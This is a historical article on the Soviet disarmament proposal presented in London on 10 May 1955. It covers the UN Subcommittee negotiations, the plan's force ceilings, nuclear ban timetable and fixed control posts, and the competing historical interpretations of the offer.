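# The Soviet disarmament proposal of May 1955 and its offer of fixed control posts

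## Disarmament talks between East and West up to May 1955

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union presented a new disarmament plan to a small United Nations committee in London. The plan combined cuts in armies with a ban on nuclear weapons, and it adopted the Western position on several points that the two sides had disputed for years. It also proposed fixed control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where international inspectors would watch for preparations for a surprise attack. Western delegates welcomed the plan, but no agreement followed, and writers on the period have explained that failure in quite different ways. The plan came after nearly a year of bargaining, and many of its terms make sense only as answers to papers already submitted in the talks.

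### The Subcommittee

The committee in London was the Subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. The General Assembly had created the Commission in January 1952 to replace two deadlocked bodies, one for atomic energy and one for conventional arms. The merger did little good, and the Commission met only once between the Assembly sessions of 1952 and 1953, according to Nogee's *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960). In November 1953 the Assembly suggested that the powers principally involved look for a solution in private.

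Britain proposed five members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The Soviet delegate wanted to add the People's Republic of China, Czechoslovakia and India. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) records that the Commission rejected the Soviet proposal by ten votes to one, with one abstention, and adopted the British text on 19 April 1954 by nine votes to one, with two abstentions. The Soviet Union therefore faced four allied governments alone. Nogee links the Soviet Union's later demand for equal numbers on each side to its dissatisfaction with Western majorities of this kind.

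The Subcommittee held five series of meetings between 1954 and 1957. The first ran from 13 May to 22 June 1954 at Lancaster House in London. The second ran from 25 February to 18 May 1955, and the Soviet Union made its 10 May proposal during it. British Movietone News' *News in Brief* (1955), a newsreel item from the opening of the second series, shows Anthony Nutting for Britain, Henry Cabot Lodge for the United States, Norman Robertson for Canada, Jules Moch for France and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union.

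The delegates met in private, on the understanding that the verbatim record would eventually be published, but the talks did not stay secret. Gromyko discussed them in an interview with the Soviet news agency TASS on 24 March 1955, and Nutting answered four days later with a statement to the House of Commons, printed in Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates. A member of Parliament later complained, in a debate also recorded in Hansard, that the official transcripts were published weeks or months late and without the documents under discussion. In the spring of 1955, outsiders therefore had to rely largely on what each government chose to disclose about the other.

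### Why inspection had blocked agreement

Both sides had said since 1946 that they wanted nuclear weapons abolished, but every attempt to agree on how had failed over inspection. Western governments would not give up their weapons unless inspectors could confirm that the Soviet Union had done the same, and Moscow would not give inspectors that much freedom. The timing of inspection mattered as much as the principle. Selwyn Lloyd, the British minister who handled the 1954 talks, told the Commons that June that inspectors had to be in place and equipped when the bans and cuts took effect (Hansard, 1954). He conceded that enforcing a ban had become much more difficult than it would have been in 1946. Each year of production added nuclear material that nobody could fully account for afterwards. In March 1955 the United States told the Subcommittee that gaps in the accounts of past production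 cast doubt on whether any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. A government could sign a treaty and open its factories, yet still hide weapons or material it had made before the inspectors came.

### From the Anglo-French plan to the papers of April 1955

Britain and France proposed a plan on 11 June 1954 that dealt mainly with the order of disarmament steps. As Lloyd summarised it, in the first phase the powers would set up a control organ, the international body responsible for inspection, and put its staff in position. In the second phase they would make half of the agreed cuts in conventional arms and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the third they would make the remaining cuts and eliminate nuclear weapons. The control organ would regulate the timing. The plan left open the size of the cuts and the powers of the organ, and Lloyd treated agreement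 on both as a condition for everything else.

The Soviet delegate declined to discuss the details. He wanted the West first to accept an immediate and unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons. A total prohibition and a one-third cut in the forces of the five permanent members of the Security Council would follow, both taking effect at the same time as the "establishment" of a control organ. Lloyd told the Commons that by "establishment" the delegate meant the start of negotiations over the organ's powers. On that reading, a ban could be in force for months or years without anyone in the field to check compliance.

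On 30 September 1954, Andrei Vyshinsky, speaking for the Soviet Union in the General Assembly, accepted the Anglo-French plan as the basis for a treaty. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, date the shift in Soviet policy from this speech, because Vyshinsky dropped the earlier Soviet demand for a nuclear ban regardless of conventional cuts or controls. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that the speech was "a welcome reply" and a reason to hope for progress (Hansard, 1954).

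Vyshinsky explained the draft on 25 October. In a first stage of six months or a year, states would make half of the agreed cuts, measured from their strength on 31 December 1953. In a second stage of the same length, they would make the other half and abolish nuclear weapons at the same time. Vyshinsky stressed that the first half of the conventional cuts would now come before any nuclear measure, and he quoted Lloyd's acknowledgement that this went further than earlier Soviet plans.

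The two sides were further apart on control than Vyshinsky acknowledged. His draft proposed a temporary commission for the first stage and a permanent organ for the second. He argued that nuclear inspection needed a larger and differently trained staff, that this staff would have nothing to do while states were cutting only conventional forces, and that waiting for it would delay the cuts. This argument had some merit, but the temporary commission would have had no right to inspect on the spot, so Western governments would have had to rely almost entirely on Soviet figures for the first half of the cuts. Vyshinsky also maintained that the Anglo-French plan really had two stages, like his own, because its first phase was only a freeze. The West wanted that phase because, as Lloyd had described it, the inspectors would take up their positions then.

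All five members of the Subcommittee nonetheless sponsored the resolution that sent the matter back to them, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously on 4 November.

The agreement lasted little more than three months. On 18 February 1955, a week before the Subcommittee reconvened, TASS carried a Soviet statement that called on states to destroy all their nuclear stocks, freeze their forces at the level of 1 January 1955 and hold military budgets at the 1955 level. Clemens and Griffiths regard it as virtually unchanged from the old Soviet position. US officials reacted in the same way, according to a Washington dispatch, *Soviet Arms Plan "Unacceptable"*, which the New Zealand newspaper the Press ran on 21 February. They said that destroying the stocks would remove the one thing that balanced the Soviet Union's mass armies, and pointed out that a freeze at that date would rule out rearming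 West Germany and Japan.

Gromyko insisted on discussing this proposal first, and it occupied most of the Subcommittee's first three weeks. Nutting objected that it did not ban production, so a state could in principle destroy its stock and begin building another. The Western delegates offered to accept the idea as one part of a full programme, but Gromyko refused.

During this argument, the four Western powers tabled a phased plan on 8 March. On 11 March Gromyko signalled a return to the autumn position, and on 18 March he submitted a detailed Soviet plan. Both plans began with a freeze on forces and military spending, then made the conventional cuts in two stages. The Western plan would stop production of nuclear weapons at the end of the first stage and the Soviet plan at the beginning of the second, which is nearly the same moment. Both would put existing nuclear material to peaceful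 uses. Clemens and Griffiths judge that the overlap was potentially broader than any East-West agreement since 1945.

The sharpest dispute that month was over the size of armies. The Western delegates proposed ceilings of between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. The Soviet side held to its proposal of a one-third cut for everyone, which Western governments had been resisting since 1948. An equal percentage cut preserves the ratio between two armies, so the larger army keeps its advantage, whereas common ceilings remove it. When Western delegates asked how many men a one-third cut would leave the Soviet Union, the Soviet delegate said that his government would supply the figure once everybody had signed the treaty.

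In April Britain and France made a concession on the timing of the nuclear ban. The Soviet plan put the ban at the halfway point of the conventional cuts, and the Western plan put it at the end. On 19 April Nutting and Moch proposed to begin it when three quarters of the cuts were complete, provided the powers agreed on drastic reductions and effective control. The United States and Canada withheld their approval until they had seen Moscow's response, a point Soviet historians later emphasized. On 21 April all four Western powers tabled a paper on the rights and powers of the control organ.

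The Soviet delegate spent the following weeks criticising both papers. He said they did not advance the work and did not meet his government's objections to the phasing or to the extensive powers the West wanted for the inspectors (Nutting reported this to the Commons on 13 June; Hansard, 1955). The table, which draws on the comparison in Clemens and Griffiths, gives the positions just before the Soviet offer.

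| Issue | Western position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Force levels | Ceilings: 1 to 1.5 million men each for the US, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | A cut of one third for all five powers |
| Timing of the nuclear ban | After all conventional cuts; under the Anglo-French offer of 19 April, after three quarters of them | At the start of the second stage, after half of the conventional cuts |
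| Number of control organs | One, with powers that grow from stage to stage | Two: a temporary one for conventional cuts, then a permanent one for nuclear disarmament |
| Passage between stages | Inspectors in position before each stage begins; the next stage depends on the control organ's report | Inspectors take up position as each stage begins; the next stage follows on a fixed schedule of 6 to 12 months |
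| Right of access | Unrestricted, to whatever installations the inspectors require for their duties | Unrestricted, but only within their supervisory functions and at sites that the parties have specified |

The first three rows of the table were open to ordinary bargaining, and Moscow gave way on them on 10 May. The last two concerned who decides. The Western scheme allowed an unsatisfactory report from the inspectors to stop the whole process, and Soviet negotiators saw this as a remnant of the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet scheme would follow a fixed timetable whatever the inspectors found, and Western delegates objected to it as automatic.

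Both texts used the words "unrestricted access", but the Soviet text applied them only to the objects of control, the sites and units that an agreement opens to inspectors, and the parties would first have to settle what those were. A government that wanted to cheat could leave a plant off the list, and inspectors would be unable to visit it.

### The political setting in spring 1955

The military balance shaped most of these positions. The United States had the stronger nuclear force and the Soviet Union the larger army, so each side stood to gain if the other's stronger force was cut first. John Bricker, a Republican senator on the congressional atomic energy committee, put the American case in February, arguing that if the United States gave up the weapons in which it led, the Russians would have to cut "manpower, submarines and tanks" as well. The American nuclear lead was also shrinking.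 The Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device in August 1953, some nine months after the first American test, and by then, Nogee writes, it had a sizable atomic stockpile.

The most pressing question in Europe was West Germany. Moscow had campaigned through the winter against its rearmament, and NATO's *Texts of Soviet Notes* (1955) lists notes to twelve member governments in December 1954 alone. The campaign failed, and West Germany joined NATO in the week before the 10 May proposal. The Soviet Union and its East European allies signed the Warsaw Pact on 14 May. The next day in Vienna, the four occupying powers signed the Austrian State Treaty, under which Soviet and Western troops left the country. Austria's leaders had promised neutrality in talks in Moscow in April, and Austria enacted it in October through a constitutional law separate from the treaty. Moscow had held up the treaty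 for years, and its decision to sign was the best evidence then available that the new Soviet leaders would make real concessions for a settlement.

The Soviet leadership was itself unsettled. Georgy Malenkov, who had become premier when Stalin died in 1953, lost the post on 8 February 1955, ten days before the TASS statement. Nikolai Bulganin replaced him with the backing of Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party. Vyacheslav Molotov stayed on as foreign minister and resisted several of the new concessions. The power struggle may help explain why Soviet policy swung back and forth that winter, though the negotiating record alone is not enough to establish this.

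President Eisenhower had appointed Harold Stassen on 19 March to review all American disarmament policy, so US delegates in London were defending positions that their own government was re-examining. The State Department's *Report of the London Working Group* shows that Western officials in London were working in late April on an approach to Moscow about a four-power conference. The invitation to a summit went out on 10 May, the same day as the Soviet proposal. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may have meant its plan to set the mood for that meeting. That is plausible, but so much happened that spring that the date fits a response to German rearmament just as well.

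Western delegates praised the 10 May proposal, but on 18 May the Western majority adjourned the Subcommittee until after the summit, over Soviet protests. At Geneva in July, Bulganin presented a revised version, while Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and aerial photography. On 6 September, soon after the Subcommittee reconvened in New York, Stassen announced a reservation that suspended every American disarmament position from before the summit. The foreign ministers failed to agree that autumn, and in March 1956 Moscow turned openly to partial measures independent of a comprehensive treaty. The Subcommittee met for the last time in September 1957 without reaching an agreement.

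## What the Soviet text offered, withheld and left vague

Yakov Malik submitted the 10 May proposal to the Subcommittee for the Soviet Union, and Soviet newspapers printed the full text the next morning. Zarya Vostoka (1955), a Communist Party daily in Soviet Georgia, ran it near a Pravda editorial defending Moscow's annulment of its wartime treaties with Britain and France. The proposal consisted of three drafts for the UN General Assembly to adopt: a declaration on ending the Cold War, an outline of a disarmament treaty, and a statement on international control. The third draft depended on the other two, because Moscow argued that full inspection would become possible only after tension had eased and the first cuts had been made.

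### The political declaration

Moscow blamed the arms race on distrust between governments, above all between the great powers, and offered an eight-point declaration to reduce that distrust. Several of the points were fairly harmless. Governments would stop propaganda for war, end discrimination in trade, exchange more delegations and tourists, and help other countries with civil nuclear energy without attaching political or military conditions.

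The rest concerned the main disputes of the Cold War. The four occupying powers would withdraw their troops from Germany without delay, except for strictly limited contingents that could stay until a further agreement. They would also limit the police forces in both parts of Germany and supervise the arrangement jointly. The permanent members of the Security Council would agree to close military bases on foreign soil. In the English version that the New Zealand Press (1955) carried in June, governments would settle Far Eastern disputes "in conformity with the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity". Beijing could read that phrase as support for its claim to Taiwan.

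The German point was the hardest for Western governments to accept. American troops would have had to withdraw across the Atlantic but Soviet troops only across Poland, and West Germany had joined NATO just days before. A spokesman quoted in the Press item *Comment on Plan* (1955) on 12 May objected that matters such as troop withdrawals from Germany lay outside the Subcommittee's scope. Percy Spender, the Australian delegate, repeated the complaint that December, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 806th Meeting* (1955).

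It is less clear whether Moscow made disarmament conditional on these political steps. The declaration would not have bound anyone, since the Assembly would only recommend, call on or consider. The treaty outline had fixed dates, and no clause required states to wait for a German settlement. But Moscow also wrote that ending the Cold War would create the conditions necessary for a broad disarmament programme. Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, took this to mean that political settlements had to come first. According to a United Nations record of the 1956 talks, he noted that Gromyko had since withdrawn that condition when answering his questions.

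The political steps had their clearest effect on inspection. According to the control draft, carrying out the declaration and the first-stage cuts "will create" the necessary trust, and "in these conditions" the inspectors would receive their wider powers. A Soviet negotiator could have presented this as a forecast. But the wording also allowed Moscow to say, if the four powers were still arguing about Germany at the end of 1956, that the conditions for wider inspection did not yet exist, while the dates for the cuts and the nuclear ban stayed in force.

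### The programme for 1956 and 1957

The second draft instructed the UN Disarmament Commission to write a treaty and submit it to the Security Council for approval. The parties would then disarm in two stages of one year each.

The first stage began with a freeze, under which every party would keep its forces and conventional arms at or below their level on 31 December 1954, and its military spending, including spending on nuclear weapons, at or below the 1954 total. Within a month of the treaty's entry into force, the five great powers would give the Disarmament Commission full official figures for their forces, conventional arms and military spending. This was more definite than what the Soviet delegate had said in March, but a government would still have had to commit itself before it learned the size of the Soviet army. The figures also did not have to cover nuclear weapons or material,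 so the treaty would have abolished stocks that no government had first been required to declare.

West Germany had no army on 31 December 1954, so if it signed the treaty, the freeze would also have prevented it from starting to raise one. Moscow did not spell out this consequence.

The proposal then set ceilings of between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. In 1956, each of the five powers would make half the cuts needed to bring its strength at the end of 1954 down to its ceiling, and it would make the other half in 1957. Arms and military budgets would fall accordingly.

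A made-up example shows how much this changed the earlier Soviet position. Suppose one country has an army of 4 million men, another has 3 million, and both must come down to 1.5 million. After half of the cuts, they have 2.75 and 2.25 million, a gap of 500,000. After three quarters, they have about 2.13 and 1.88 million, a gap of 250,000. Under the Soviet plan of March, both countries would have cut their armies by a third, and the nuclear ban would have begun halfway through, when they still had 3.33 and 2.5 million men, a gap of about 830,000. For a government that relied on nuclear weapons to offset an opponent's larger army, the change in the formula mattered at least as much as the change in timing.

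The ceilings were not final, however. Moscow repeated the Western range of 1 to 1.5 million troops without choosing a number, and did not say that the three largest powers had to adopt the same figure. China's place was also uncertain. The government on Taiwan held China's UN seat, but the draft called for discussing China's obligations with the People's Republic, which had no part in the talks.

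A world conference would meet no later than the first half of 1956 to set force limits for all other states, taking account of population, geography, economics and politics. Their forces would have to be considerably smaller than those of the five permanent members. According to Clemens and Griffiths, NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000 men at the time. The conference would have had to decide whether that was considerably smaller than the 650,000 allowed to Britain and France.

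The nuclear measures came in several steps:

- When the first cuts began, states would solemnly promise not to use nuclear weapons. The only exception was defence against aggression, and only if the Security Council had decided to allow it.
- Also during 1956, and as one of the first measures of the whole programme, the nuclear powers would stop testing. An international commission would watch for tests and report to the Security Council and the General Assembly.
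- At the start of 1957, states would stop producing nuclear weapons immediately.
- Once the powers had made 75 per cent of all the conventional cuts, a complete ban on the use of nuclear weapons would take effect. States would then destroy their weapons while they made the last 25 per cent of the cuts, and finish both by the end of 1957. All nuclear material would go to peaceful uses.

If the cuts went ahead at an even pace, they would reach the 75 per cent point in the middle of 1957, leaving the nuclear powers about six months to dismantle every nuclear weapon they owned. Clemens and Griffiths count the timetable among the proposal's unresolved problems. It looks even tighter given that no treaty text existed in May 1955. Negotiators would have had to write one, get it through the Security Council and bring it into force in time for large cuts during 1956.

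The test ban was the most novel of these measures. Clemens and Griffiths point out that no great power had proposed one before. Monitoring it did not require finding hidden material, since a state breaks a test ban by setting off an explosion. Moscow proposed a supervising commission separate from the control organ but did not say who its members would be, what instruments it would use, or whether it could place observers inside the countries it watched.

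This part of the proposal returned to foreign bases and made closing them a treaty obligation. States would promise in 1956 to close all their military, naval and air bases on other countries' territory, and would finish closing them in 1957. They would negotiate separately over which bases to close first. The rule applied to every state but would have affected some more than others. Spender argued that it would destroy NATO and leave Soviet strength in Eastern Europe untouched. Moscow had not defined a base, so it was unclear whether a Soviet garrison in Hungary would count as one. Either way, the United States depended much more on overseas airfields than the Soviet Union did, and the Western plans had contained nothing comparable.

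Clemens and Griffiths identify four points on which Moscow moved to the Western position, and these are the first four rows of the table.

| Provision | Terms on 10 May | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Force levels | 1 to 1.5 million for the US, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 for Britain and France | Western proposal of March 1955 |
| Start of the nuclear ban | After 75 per cent of the conventional cuts | Anglo-French offer of 19 April |
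| Control organ | One organ, with powers that grow in the second stage | Western position |
| Baseline for the freeze | Forces at the end of 1954, spending during 1954 | Western position |
| End of nuclear weapons production | Start of the second stage | Soviet plan of 18 March |
| Passage between stages | Fixed dates | Soviet position |
| Foreign bases | All closed by the end of 1957 | Soviet demand |
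| Nuclear test ban | During the first stage | New Soviet proposal |
| Control posts | From the first stage onwards | New Soviet proposal |

The four concessions varied in size. The ceilings and the 75 per cent rule settled arguments that had taken up most of the spring. The new baseline changed little for troops, because the Soviet statement of February had used 1 January 1955, one day later. It made a real difference only to the limit on spending. The single control organ falls in between, because its value to the West depended on what its inspectors could do in the first stage.

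### The Soviet argument about inspection

Before proposing the control organ, Moscow explained at length why international control could not yet work. This explanation is an odd preface to a treaty and probably the most discussed passage in the document.

The explanation began with the distrust between governments, which Moscow said was so great that they obstructed even visits by agricultural and cultural delegations. They would hardly open their factories, especially weapons factories, to foreign inspectors. States with legitimate fears for their security could not be expected to give others access to the resources that security depended on. An inspection agreement in these circumstances might turn out to be a mere formality.

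The proposal then described a technical problem. An industry that produced nuclear energy for peaceful purposes could also accumulate growing quantities of explosive material, which would make it feasible for a government to build bombs on a large scale. There were therefore "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making weapons in secret, even with a formal control agreement in force. An aggressor could use such weapons for a sudden attack on states that had kept their promises. The Soviet government concluded that, until governments trusted each other, a control agreement would only dull people's vigilance and create "a false sense of security".

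Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, put the point more bluntly on 11 May at the conference in Warsaw that founded the Warsaw Pact. Clemens and Griffiths quote his remark: "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." The publishers of the English edition emphasized control instead. They included the phrase *Strict international control and inspection* in the long title of their pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), which appeared in New York with the full text. Several paragraphs of that text explain why such control was not yet possible.

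Clemens and Griffiths read the passage as acknowledging that stockpiles could be hidden, as Western governments had maintained for years, and they conclude that it ended Soviet demands for a simple ban without inspection. That is broadly right, but the first-stage promise not to use nuclear weapons still resembled the old demand, since it would take effect before any nuclear inspection began.

The other qualification is that the American warning of March 1955 concerned past production, while the Soviet passage was mainly about the future, when a government might divert material from civil plants and make weapons in secret after signing. Inspectors stationed at those plants could make diversion harder. They could do much less about bombs built years earlier and moved to a warehouse, because they would have no reliable total to check the government's declaration against. Spender told the UN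 in December that no method yet existed for discovering the extent of past production. Moscow therefore reached the same conclusion as Western experts, but it argued from the easier half of the problem.

### What the inspectors could do

On this pessimistic account, inspectors could not reliably find bombs, but they could still watch armies, and Moscow based its proposal on that. A government preparing a major war would have to concentrate large formations with their aircraft, artillery, tanks and ships, and could do so only through important junctions, ports and airfields. In the Soviet view, nuclear weapons had made such places more important, because armies of millions would still decide the outcome of any large war.

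In the first stage, the control organ would set up control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main motor highways and airfields in all the states concerned, on a reciprocal basis. The posts were meant to make sure that there was no dangerous concentration of land, air or naval forces. The organ could also demand information from governments about the progress of the cuts. It would have unimpeded access to records of military budgets, including all decisions on them by legislative and executive bodies.

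The budget clause has received less attention than the control posts, though on paper it was a considerable concession for a state as secretive as the Soviet Union. Inspectors could have learned a great deal from a complete set of executive decisions on military spending. But they would have depended on the host government to supply all of them, and a government that hid part of its army could also hide the funding for it.

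The first-stage powers were wider than those in Vyshinsky's plan of September 1954, which had given a temporary commission no right to inspect on the spot. For the first time, inspectors would be present on Soviet soil during the conventional cuts. But the posts were meant to warn of an attack, and the proposal did not task them with counting soldiers or checking that divisions had disbanded. To verify the first half of the cuts, the control organ would have had to rely on official figures and budget papers.

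The control organ's powers would grow in the second stage. It would conduct permanent inspection to the extent necessary to ensure that all states observed the treaty. It would keep inspectors permanently in every country that signed, with unimpeded access at any time to all objects of control, "within the limits of the supervisory functions they exercise". The organ would recruit its inspection staff internationally. The control posts would continue to operate alongside the inspectors.

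This was far-reaching language, and in December 1955 Nutting did not give it full credit. He told the General Assembly's First Committee that inspectors at railway stations could not show that a country was reducing its forces. He said they needed access to barracks, depots and arms factories, which the Soviet proposals did not provide. His description fits the first stage well. In the second stage, access to a barracks depended on what counted as an object of control, which Moscow had not specified. Nutting rightly asked the Soviet delegation to state whether the control organ could enter such places.

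### The missing details

The 10 May proposal left open April's dispute over what counted as an object of control. It gave inspectors access to all such objects but contained no list of them and no procedure for making one. Inspectors could have gone almost anywhere if they were allowed to add sites on suspicion, but a secret plant would have stayed closed to them if the parties had to agree on each site. The issue was still unresolved in the autumn. The United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955) lists a separate French paper on the objects to be placed under control, along with French papers on the control organ's structure and powers and a British paper on the organ as a whole.

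The description of the control posts was just as incomplete. Moscow gave no number for any country and did not explain what "reciprocal" meant. It could have meant equal numbers of posts or posts at equivalent places, which would have produced quite different results because the countries differed so much in size and transport systems. It was also unclear which states were "concerned", and so whether Poland, both parts of Germany or American bases in Britain would have posts. The category of airfields might have included military bomber bases or only civil airports, and observers would have seen quite different things at each.

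The text also did not settle who would serve at the posts in 1956, because the clause on international recruitment appeared only among the second-stage powers, for inspection. It did not specify whether a host government could reject individual inspectors, choose their interpreters or limit their working hours. The proposal did not authorise inspectors to leave their post, even to look at a siding a few kilometres away.

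A system meant to warn of surprise attack depended above all on communications. Inspectors who saw tanks passing through a junction at night would have needed a fast and secure way to report them. The proposal did not mention radios, codes or telephone lines, or specify who would receive the reports. It also set no standard for a "dangerous concentration". Armies move large forces for annual manoeuvres, and without advance notice of exercises or an agreed threshold, inspectors would have had to judge for themselves whether a movement was threatening.

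The starting date for the posts was also vague. They belonged to the first stage, but no clause required them to be in place before the cuts began. Spender listed the timing of the control organ among the proposal's obscure points. He thought verification was especially important during the first stage, when a state might still concentrate forces without the organ's knowledge.

Some of the omissions need not have been evasive. Moscow acknowledged that the document contained only principles, and the last clause called for a more exact definition of the organ's powers and for detailed instructions. Negotiators usually settle the number of posts and the rules for radios after they have agreed to have posts, and the Subcommittee adjourned eight days after receiving the proposal. The failure to define the objects of control is harder to explain this way, because the two sides had just spent weeks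 disputing the definition and Moscow knew how much depended on it.

### Violations and the veto

If the control organ found that a state had broken the treaty, it could only recommend measures of "prevention" and "suppression" to the Security Council. Under the UN Charter, any of the council's five permanent members can veto such a decision. The treaty would have cut the forces of these same five powers, which included every state that then had nuclear weapons. Either the Soviet Union or the United States could therefore have vetoed measures against itself.

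The promise not to use nuclear weapons raised the problem more immediately. During the first stage, a state under attack could use them only after a decision by the Security Council. If the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe with conventional forces in 1956, the United States could not lawfully have replied with nuclear weapons unless the Soviet Union let the council approve it. Spender insisted that states keep the right to use nuclear weapons in defence during this stage. His objection was strong, because under the plan's timetable the larger armies would still have been well above their ceilings.

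No international body could coerce a great power, with or without a veto, so the practical remedy for a violation by one was for the other parties to stop disarming. The Western plan had provided for something close to that, since the next stage would not begin without a satisfactory report from the inspectors. The Soviet proposal had no such provision. It set dates for 1956 and 1957 and did not explain what the other parties could do if the organ reported a violation and the Security Council failed to act. Governments would probably have suspended their own cuts anyway, but each would then have had to defend a breach of the timetable.

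Reports on nuclear tests were a partial exception. The test commission would report to the General Assembly as well as the Security Council, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. The Assembly could not enforce anything either, but a state that tested a bomb could not have vetoed a debate there on the report.

### Abolishing weapons that inspectors could not find

Clemens and Griffiths see an "inner contradiction" in the proposal. Moscow argued that a control agreement might be dangerous because a government could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out. It then proposed that every nuclear power destroy its weapons by the end of 1957, under an agreement with the same weakness. The danger would also grow as disarmament advanced, because twenty hidden bombs add little to a country's power when its rivals have hundreds, but could decide a war when everyone else has none.

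Moscow's main answer was that trust would grow. The political declaration, the first cuts and the control posts would improve relations until, as Clemens and Griffiths interpret the plan, governments either allowed unrestricted inspection or no longer felt they needed it. Trust could have helped with the political half of the Soviet argument, because a less frightened government might open its factories. But it could only have made governments less inclined to hide material and less worried that others had, without making hidden material easier to find. The timetable allowed about eighteen months for this change before the nuclear ban took effect.

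In the December debate, the Brazilian delegate, de Freitas Valle, objected that the Soviet Union wanted to go ahead with a detailed disarmament treaty while admitting that there was neither an effective system of control nor an atmosphere of trust. He preferred to build confidence and devise controls first, then return to the Soviet programme. Leo Mates of Yugoslavia disagreed the next day (United Nations, *First Committee, 807th Meeting*, 1955). Mates accepted that the technical difficulties were formidable, but argued that they became insurmountable only when minimum trust was also lacking. He also thought that a world full of hydrogen bombs would never reach such perfect trust that inspection no longer mattered, and that if it did, nobody would need to worry about arms.

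The control posts offered a more concrete answer. In the Soviet view, a government with a few secret bombs would still need an army to win a war, and it could not hide that army's movement through ports and rail junctions. Observers could therefore guard against the use of hidden weapons without finding them. This works only if a nuclear attack has to be accompanied by large, visible movements on the ground. But Moscow itself warned of a sudden nuclear attack, which bombers could launch from airfields where no inspector was present.

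The Western plan contained the same contradiction. It also ended with the elimination of all nuclear weapons, although the US government doubted that any plan could guarantee this. Broader access for inspectors would have reduced the risk of new secret production, but doubt about old stocks would have remained. This difficulty affected the test ban and the control posts less than the rest of the Soviet programme. Neither required a complete account of nuclear material, and states could in principle have adopted both without first agreeing to abolish the bomb.

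## Three readings of the offer

Historians have never agreed on why Moscow made the 10 May proposal or who was responsible for its failure. Some regard it as a serious offer that the West failed to take up, others as propaganda meant to delay German rearmament and weaken NATO. Others take a middle position, arguing that Moscow was ready to carry out a small part of its plan, above all the control posts, because that part suited Soviet interests. Most of these writers had little or no access to Soviet government papers, so they relied on the proposal's text, the minutes of the Subcommittee and the Soviet press, and often drew opposite conclusions from the same passage.

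### A serious opening that the West let pass

Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who had worked for disarmament since the League of Nations era, gave this view its classic form in *The Arms Race* (1958), drawing on the Subcommittee's verbatim records. Three decades later the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who also used declassified US documents, concluded in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) that by May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish politician and disarmament negotiator, held both superpowers responsible for the danger of nuclear war. But according to Kirkus Reviews, her book *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) also charged the United States with sabotaging several major openings for disarmament.

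The argument has four premises:

1. The Western powers had themselves proposed the main terms on the size of armies and the timing of the nuclear ban.
2. Moscow accepted those terms, and Western delegates acknowledged it.
3. The remaining disputes were of a kind that negotiators can settle, and the Soviet delegation wanted to go on talking.
4. Western governments adjourned the talks, ignored the plan at the summit and then suspended their own positions.

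It follows that the West rejected a treaty, or at least a serious attempt to negotiate one, just when the Soviet Union had accepted the West's own proposals.

The record supports the second premise well. Clemens and Griffiths quote the first reactions in the Subcommittee. Moch called the Soviet move "historic" and said it looked "too good to be true". James Wadsworth of the United States was "gratified" that Moscow had largely accepted Western concepts, and Nutting spoke of "a significant advance". The delegates were speaking in private session, so they had less reason to perform, although they knew the record would eventually become public. At Geneva in July, the Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended that spring. Their only reply to Bulganin's revised plan was that static control posts could not guard against surprise attack.

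Some American commentators made a similar case at the time. The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet*, an editorial published before the summit, set two tests for a disarmament plan: the plan had to lead to universal, enforced disarmament, and it could not put either side at a military disadvantage along the way. The editorial concluded that the Soviet outline neither clearly passed nor clearly failed these tests, and that it deserved detailed negotiation.

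They also published estimates of the forces involved, 4.5 million men for the Soviet Union and 3.2 million for the United States. To reach the ceiling of 1.5 million each, Moscow would have had to release 3 million men and Washington 1.7 million. At the end of 1956, halfway through the cuts, the Soviet Union would have had 3 million men and the United States 2.35 million. The Soviet lead would have fallen from 1.3 million to 650,000 before either side had to stop making nuclear weapons. The calculation leaves out the 1.43 million men in the armies of the Soviet Union's allies, whose limits a later conference was to set, but it explains why the editors took the offer seriously.

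The editors considered the harder clauses negotiable too. They noted that the United States would need much longer to reactivate a base in Pakistan than the Soviet Union would need to call a division back up, so closing bases would upset the balance if the agreement broke down. They proposed putting the bases on standby instead, like mothballed warships. They also expected negotiation over the list of objects of control.

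The editors explained Moscow's interest in a deal by pointing to the Austrian settlement, the approach to Yugoslavia and a new debate in the Soviet press about the effects of nuclear war. "For no man tinkers with success," they wrote. They added that the arms burden was straining the Soviet economy beyond its capacity. That last argument has not held up well. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths 1965), the main report to which the study by Clemens and Griffiths was an annex, found that Soviet industry grew faster in 1954–56 than at any other time in the decade after 1952. It concluded that economic pressure gave Moscow no urgent reason to disarm.

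The third premise, that the remaining disputes were manageable, is the most open to challenge. Hansard records that the Labour member William Warbey put it to the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, in the Commons on 30 November 1955. Warbey said that Moscow had accepted the Western ceilings and the delay in the nuclear ban, and had gone "a long way" towards Western ideas on inspection. He asked what gap remained and why the government could not close it quickly. Macmillan answered that the West had made its offers on condition that they formed part of a comprehensive agreement with effective control, and that the Soviet government had not yet accepted adequate measures of control. When Warbey pressed him, Macmillan went further and said that Moscow had "never accepted control".

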